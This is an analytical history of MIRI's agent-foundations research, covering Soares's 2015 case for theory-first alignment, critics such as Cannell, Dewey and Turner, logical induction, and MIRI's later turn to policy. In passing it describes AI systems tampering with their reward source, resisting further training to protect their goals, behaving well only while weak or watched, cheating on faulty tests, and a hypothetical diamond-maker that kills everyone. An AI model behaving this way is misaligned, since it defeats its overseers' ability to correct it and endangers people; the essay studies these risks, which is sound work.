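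A person would conclude that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and carry on. Nobody had a formula for making a machine do the same. Soares wanted the system's world-model, its internal representation of its surroundings, to have several levels, so that the system could discover a deeper level of physics without losing track of its goal. He didn't know how to write such a model even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

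The atomic agent also illustrates what Soares thought theory was good for. He writes that probability theory lets engineers check whether a system gives zero probability to any possibility, because the system could never learn that such a possibility is true. The agent fails in this way, and one can see this on paper without building it.

### Does history show that theory comes first?

Soares argues that a solution in principle is useful even if nobody ever runs it, and his main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside. But he also argued that no machine *could* play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move has to follow from any other.

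In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. The search would take far too long to run, so Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used shortcuts to search Shannon's tree. Somebody with only Poe's understanding of computer chess could not have begun to write Deep Blue.

Soares gives other examples. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing developed a theory of computation that proved useful once computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability firm foundations after others had reasoned themselves into paradoxes for hundreds of years. DeepMind's founders counted the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, on how to solve reward problems in principle, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on general AI.

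These cases show that people can sometimes lay useful foundations decades ahead, but not that foundations have to come first. Some of them suggest that practice can come before theory. Charles Babbage was designing calculating machines a century before Turing's theory. Gamblers and insurers used probability long before Kolmogorov published his axioms in 1933. Outside Soares's list, engineers had been building steam engines for over a century when Sadi Carnot explained the limits of their efficiency in 1824.

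Soares also chose examples that he knew had worked. To estimate a new project's odds, one would need to count the failures too. One famous failure is David Hilbert's programme to prove that mathematics is free of contradictions, which Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 could not succeed in the form Hilbert wanted. The programme was still fruitful, because one of Hilbert's questions led to Turing's theory. But a failure with useful by-products is not much help to people who need to make a machine safe before anyone turns it on.

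Soares and Fallenstein concede that application has often preceded theory. They claim only that certain insights must come first where mistakes can cost lives. This claim is easier to defend, but mistakes in chess don't cost lives, and the other examples don't show that safety required theory to come first. The historical examples support the claim that MIRI's project was possible, but the claim that it was necessary still depends on the argument about testing.

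### The objections of 2015

When Soares posted the piece on LessWrong, an online forum, the most detailed criticism of MIRI's approach came from Jacob Cannell, who thought it reflected an outdated kind of computer science. He compared machine learning to computer graphics, where programmers combine many approximations and judge them by results because the full system is too complicated to analyse formally. He asked why researchers shouldn't test safety early on a population of 100 childlike AIs, and keep the safest designs as the population grows and becomes more intelligent.

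Soares answered that he was not looking for exact solutions, and that even AIXI can never be certain what its environment is. He would be astonished if the answer about world-models did not involve a lot of statistics. He gave the example of the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that used many ad hoc rules to reason from databases of facts. Judea Pearl and others later found a general way to represent uncertain causes and effects, which replaced a whole class of ad hoc solutions, so the builders of expert systems would have been wrong to say that the world was too messy for anything better.

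This is a good reply to the claim that messy problems have no tidy theory. It is less good as a defence of putting theory first, because Pearl's work came after people had built expert systems and struggled with them. Cannell added that Pearl's work had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them much more widely.

Another commenter objected that such AIs, like the stamp collector that trades while it is weak, would have a reason to behave well whatever their goals were. A hundred good results might then be little better evidence than one. Cannell proposed testing AIs in simulated worlds without letting them know they had creators to please. That would help if it worked, but it is hard to do with models that learn from human writing, which includes a lot about how people test AI.

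Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a system build a multi-level model of the world, and he strongly expected a clear explanation. He wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to say instead that "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell did expect neural networks, but thought that programmers would have "pretty detailed knowledge" of what their circuits were doing. The "big neural net" answer, which neither man expected, has turned out to be the closest of the three.

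Kaj Sotala objected more specifically that assuming unlimited computing power can direct attention to the wrong problem. AIXI can derive everything from one fundamental model, so it matters a great deal if that model contains no carbon atoms. A real system would have no single true model and would have to switch between rough and detailed ones as needed, so the useful question would be how to keep its concept of carbon connected across all of them. Sotala expected AI developers to solve that anyway, since any general AI would need a solution. If so, the problem fails MIRI's own requirement that the problems it works on be uncrowded.

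Arbital partly agrees. It accepts that a realistic diamond-maker would use models at several levels, and that the problem would arise long before the system discovered any new physics, as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. So limited computing power changes the problem without removing it. Sotala's point about who would solve the problem is harder to answer. Developers do need systems that keep their concepts consistent, since other systems would be of little use.

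### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky defends the general method in *Unbounded analysis*. He argues that if you cannot solve a problem with infinite computing power, you cannot solve it with less, and you are probably confused about what the work consists of. He imagines a programmer who writes a chess program around a quantity called the "ideal goodness" of each move. The programmer gets the board display and move input working, then reaches the part that calculates goodness and discovers that the phrase never specified anything. Trying to outline the program on a whiteboard would have exposed the gap sooner.

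Soares also thinks exact specifications make arguments easier to settle. Hutter defined AIXI so precisely that critics could show it would tamper with the source of its reward, and nobody could reply that they had meant something else.

Soares admits that the method has pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so some mistakes are more likely to survive. Researchers can also simplify away the thing that confused them. For example, if they want to know how an agent could trust a smarter successor, they might assume that the agent can simulate the successor exactly. This removes the problem, but only because the agent now has to be bigger than the successor. They can also hide the difficulty in an extra term without saying how to calculate it. Soares thinks one warning sign is that a paper was too easy to write.

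Soares's main argument is right about programs, because any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one. But training can produce systems that no engineer could have written, just as natural selection, which involves no understanding, produced minds that can pursue diamonds. Failing the whiteboard test shows that people don't understand a problem, but they may still be able to build something that solves it. Soares would agree, and would say that the danger comes from building it without that understanding.

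### The 2022 exchange

In "A shot at the diamond-alignment problem" (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, instead tells a story about how ordinary training might produce a diamond-making AI. He stresses that many of the story's details are made up.

In the story, a large neural network has already learned about the world from data, including what a diamond is. Developers put it in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They penalise it for approaching chairs, sapphires and other shiny objects, so that only the concept of a diamond reliably predicts reward. Training strengthens whatever led to the reward, and the AI comes to act on that concept. Nobody has to define "diamond", because the network uses the concept it already has.

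As the AI becomes smarter, it protects its goal from further training, for the same reason as the system in Soares's cancer example. But here the goal is the one the developers wanted. In the end, the AI kills everyone and makes an enormous number of diamonds. Turner counts this as a success, since the exercise is only about whether an AI can end up with the goal its developers intended.

Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*. Shard theory is the view that training creates many separate motivations, or shards, that become active in different situations. Soares expected the AI to pick up other goals, such as being near diamonds or collecting glittering things, and still more from whatever tasks taught it to think. He thought nobody could be confident that the goal of making diamond would prevail when the AI later reflected on its conflicting motivations.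 He also said that Turner had changed the problem. The original challenge required more than an AI that makes some diamond, and even if Turner's method worked a little, nobody would learn from it how to aim an idealised mind reliably at a target.

Turner had never claimed to solve the original problem, and thought that MIRI should not have chosen it. Turner considered it unnatural to aim for an AI that purely maximises one quantity. Assuming unlimited computing power also encourages people to imagine an agent that searches every possible plan for the highest score, and Turner considered such an agent basically impossible to align. Turner answered the charge of not teaching anything with an example from computer vision, where "use deep learning" is good advice even though it doesn't explain how a vision system will work inside.

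Turner is right that a method can be real progress even if no one can explain why it works. But the comparison with vision is weakest on the point that most worried Soares, because people can correct a vision system that makes mistakes, but not the AI in Turner's story, which takes over the world. Turner lists several things that would have to go right first, including that the AI keeps its concept of a diamond when it radically revises its picture of itself and the world. That is close to the problem Soares had described in 2015, but Turner expected to learn about much of this by experiment, for instance by training weaker models and looking inside them to see whether they had formed the intended concept.

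## What did reviewers make of the approach, and why did MIRI change course?

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, asked twelve reviewers to assess recent MIRI papers before it decided on a grant. The reviewers were four of its own technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The advisers included Paul Christiano, who had worked on MIRI's problems, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) replied to the reviews of three papers. Open Philanthropy later referred to five, perhaps because its list also included an unpublished draft and a secret result.

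### What the reviewers criticised

One paper was about self-trust in systems that reason by proof. Such a system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. This matters if it has to approve a successor that reasons the same way, because it has no proof that the successor's conclusions will be reliable. The paper describes building a limited form of self-trust into HOL, a program for checking proofs. An external reviewer placed the project in the "high-risk-high-reward quadrant" and noted that nobody had tried the method on a program that actually modified itself.

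Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem would ever arise in practical AI systems, since they would rely mostly on rules of thumb and evidence. Soares agreed that nobody should build real systems out of theorem provers, but he argued that if a rule of thumb approximates an ideal that doesn't work, the rule probably won't work well either. This argument applies only to rules that approximate such an ideal, and Soares acknowledged that people mostly trust their own reasoning without a proof that it is sound.

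An adviser also suggested a simple fix: let each system trust the next for some large but finite number of generations. Soares thought this would leave the underlying problem unsolved. Here he linked to "MIRI's Approach" and explained that MIRI usually chose its problems with the Jupiter-sized computer in mind, rather than by working backwards from an imagined disaster.

The other two papers were about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not been able to work out. One reviewer found gaps in a proof in one of these papers and said that the validity of the results "cannot be established". MIRI published clarifications. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect. Another reviewer wrote that the same paper added very little to existing knowledge,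 and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. He had otherwise predicted the reception fairly well, giving "meh" a probability of 57% to 65% as the external verdict on each of the three papers.

An adviser made the most damaging criticism, objecting to the kind of guarantee MIRI was proving. The theorems described what a system would do given unlimited time, so a system could satisfy them while being certain of something false today, as long as it corrected the mistake later. The adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to overestimate how good a system's situation is and had already improved working systems. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it anyway.

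He traced the remaining disagreement to two questions: how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. An expert can check a proof without having a view on either question, so the external reviews are better evidence about the quality of the papers than about the strategy. The advisers had thought about both questions and were also sceptical.

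Open Philanthropy tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, partly to compensate for the effort of taking part in the evaluation, and $3.75 million in 2017.

### Logical induction

Soares did not find either paper on logical uncertainty compelling by itself. He valued them because they led to *logical induction*. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI worked out in 2016, is the best test of what the programme could produce.

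Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably think there is a 10% chance that it is a 5. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. Anyone certain of the definition must give its being a 5 a probability of 0 or 1.

The method in one of the two papers respected logical relations. If two statements could not both be true, their probabilities never added up to more than 1, even when nobody knew which was true. The other paper's method learned patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi, it would treat 5 and 3 as equally likely in a distant position. But the simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible.

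Logical induction achieves both by treating probabilities as prices. Imagine a ticket for each statement that pays $1 if the statement proves true. The system has to set its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Two examples with invented prices show what this rules out:

- **Breaking a logical relation.** The system charges 60 cents for "this digit is even" and 60 cents for "this digit is odd". A trader sells both tickets for $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the digit is. Repeating this over many digits would bring in unlimited profit, so the two prices must come to add up to $1.
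- **Missing a pattern.** The system charges 20 cents for each ticket saying that some distant digit is a 5, although only one digit in ten is. A trader who sells a thousand tickets collects $200 and pays out about $100. The price must therefore fall towards 10 cents.

This was a real advance on a problem that had no good general solution. A computer could in principle run the method, unlike AIXI in its full form. But it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees are also about what happens eventually, so the adviser's objection still applies.

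Two years later, Soares wrote that logical induction gave "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" in mathematics, though not a full account of how such reasoning works. Nobody appears to have applied logical induction to a working AI system. The models that now prove difficult theorems learned through training which ideas are worth trying.

### Dewey's 10 per cent

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, assessed one part of MIRI's research in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). This part, which MIRI called highly reliable agent design (HRAD), tried to give a complete and principled account of how an agent should reason and decide. Logical uncertainty was one of its main topics.

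Dewey and his colleagues had spent over a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD, but failed to find one that was both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. He instead used a simple argument that designers who lack a satisfying account of how advanced AI should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small ones could be catastrophic once people can no longer correct the system.

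He agreed with much of this, but gave only about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned systems if they did little other alignment research. He lowered the estimate to about 10% after taking other research into account. Both estimates are conditional on HRAD reaching maturity, so MIRI's overall chance of success would have to be lower.

Dewey mainly doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair one, and AIXI, the nearest example, apparently had not. HRAD also had few strong supporters among AI researchers. Dewey thought MIRI's isolation from universities might explain this, because he believed philosophers had neglected its good work on decision theory for a similar reason. But on this point he gave the most weight to the opinion of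 the advisers, who knew MIRI's work well and were still unimpressed.

A commenter noticed that all four advisers had a background in machine learning or favoured alignment methods based on it. That is a reasonable worry about the panel, although another commenter replied that Christiano had started with MIRI's approach and moved away from it.

The figure fell from 20% to 10% because Dewey preferred to train systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. Such a system might not need a perfect grasp of human values. Christiano, whose work Dewey drew on, argued that even a rough grasp would lead it to ask what people wanted and avoid manipulating them, and that it would reach better answers as a result. Dewey also wanted systems that became more cautious in unfamiliar situations. If the approach needed more theory, he expected some early failures to show this.

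In the comments, Soares agreed with most of the summary but not with its account of how things go wrong. He was worried about early design choices that look minor but are hard to undo, and didn't expect every small bug to cause a catastrophe. He compared these choices to a 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought the most likely failures were that a careful team couldn't build general AI at all, or could see that its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in time. He said AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that the field already had, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better examples of useful theory.

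Dewey was right about which approach would fit the systems that companies went on to build. Human feedback became a standard part of training language models. But he wanted people to approve the *reasoning*, and companies have largely rewarded results, so his preferred approach has been only partly tried. Rewarding results can miss bad reasoning, as it has with models that cheat on faulty tests.

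### Four cases for the same research

Part of the trouble was that people defended HRAD for different reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four cases:

| Case | What the research has to provide | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety | It might also speed up the development of dangerous AI |
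| Deconfusion | Clearer ideas about agents and reasoning, with or without an exact theory | Other research might clarify them better, and inexact ideas might not carry over to real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory, or the theory too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do, however people built it | The same, and the demand is much greater |

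Only the first case is modest. Each of the others holds that nobody can align smarter-than-human AI without this kind of research.

Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who argued for deconfusion and none who argued for prediction. Dewey directed his objections at an exact theory. The two sides made so little headway partly because Dewey asked whether the theory would describe real systems, while Soares mostly argued that it would help people think clearly about them.

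Deconfusion is easier to defend but hard to test. A theory meant to predict a system's behaviour can fail visibly, whereas researchers who aim for clearer thinking are themselves the main judges of whether they have achieved it.

### From deconfusion to policy

In 2017 MIRI began a second line of research alongside the first. Soares (2018) described it in an update written with other MIRI staff. The researchers would build software to test their ideas. They hoped to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, with a method that was as widely applicable but much easier to understand and align. MIRI kept the technical details private because it feared helping others build dangerous systems sooner.

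In the update, Soares named deconfusion as the purpose of both lines of research, and defined it as becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, at ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts worked out by later mathematicians such as Georg Cantor. He wanted MIRI to clear up similar confusion about words like "optimisation". The term "deconfusion" was new, but the idea was close to the thinking behind MIRI's choice of problems in 2015.

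In December 2020 Soares announced that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and MIRI was looking for other plans.

This verdict applied to the 2017 research. MIRI still supported the older programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022. But the two were closely related, and the 2018 update said that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The failure is therefore some evidence against the hope behind both programmes, but very little evidence against the older programme's mathematical results. Since MIRI never published the details, outsiders can't say much about why the new work failed.

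MIRI has been less definite about the 2015 programme. In 2018 it listed logical induction and several related results among its successes. In January 2024 it said the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress relative to what was needed. During MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2025, an employee speaking personally called the old programme "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency, and said the later push had produced essentially nothing. These judgements are compatible because a programme can produce good ideas and still be far from solving its problem.

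The January 2024 statement also announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, gave two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and since the release of ChatGPT the public and politicians had been more receptive to its warnings than it had expected. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. One staff member disagreed, arguing in a footnote that MIRI could still contribute most through research in the longer term.

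MIRI concluded that the theory would not be ready in time, not that its critics had been right about theory. That is still a serious failure for a programme whose purpose was to start early enough.

By December 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky, whose main recent project had been their book. A second team worked on technical governance questions, such as how to monitor the computing power used for AI and what an agreement to stop should include. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. Its 2026 report on reward hacking covers a very different subject from the diamond problem.

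### Ngo's retrospectives

In August 2026 Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before turning to agent foundations research, published two posts about what went wrong in the field. He admits he could be seen as promoting his own line of work, but says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

The first post credits MIRI and the community around it with unusually clear thinking about general AI when most researchers dismissed the subject. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment research that still consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. He criticizes Open Philanthropy for funding more prestigious groups. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI. Ngo thinks MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, and that Dewey was wrong to defer to researchers who didn't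 yet take the danger seriously.

This is unfair to Dewey, who relied most on advisers who did take it seriously. It also overlooks that people who are right about a danger may still choose the wrong way to deal with it. Lack of money doesn't explain the failure of the 2017 research either, because MIRI's spending peaked in 2020, the year Soares gave up on that research.

The second post, Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), quotes Soares's 2015 question about what would remain unsolved if the challenge were far simpler. Ngo uses the question to show that MIRI was trying to understand the subject, rather than choosing its research mainly by calculating whether it would help safety more than it helped AI in general. He says the researchers who later justified their work by such calculations ended up speeding up AI. His main example is learning from human feedback, which alignment researchers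 developed at OpenAI. It helped make ChatGPT possible there, and ChatGPT brought many billions of dollars into the field.

Ngo gives MIRI credit for keeping research private when it feared publication would be harmful. He also grants that Christiano was right that progress would be more gradual than Yudkowsky predicted, and that general AI might need no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. But he thinks MIRI and Christiano both made the mistake of treating a theory of intelligence mainly as a way to build an aligned system from scratch, and overlooking that it might be used to align neural networks others had built without one.

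Some commenters on the first post challenged Ngo's flattering view of MIRI. One pointed out that MIRI itself had once planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo answered that this plan would have failed gracefully, because its first step was to solve the theory. Another commenter doubted that intelligence was simple enough for a theory like those in physics, and Ngo replied that people could have said the same about physics before Newton. A third suggested that making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, in which case a better strategy may not have been available.

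The replies to the second post were partly about incentives. One researcher described how a group in Prague had avoided publishing ideas that might make AI more capable, then struggled to keep people and get funding. The head of Anthropic's team for supervising advanced models objected to restricting which questions researchers may ask, considering this contrary to real science.

The most telling response came from a researcher who had worked on agent foundations from very early on and had contributed the main idea behind one of the field's best-known results. The researcher loved the subject but didn't think it had much to do with aligning the AI systems companies are now developing. Ngo hopes it can help align neural networks, but he gives no example of it having done so.
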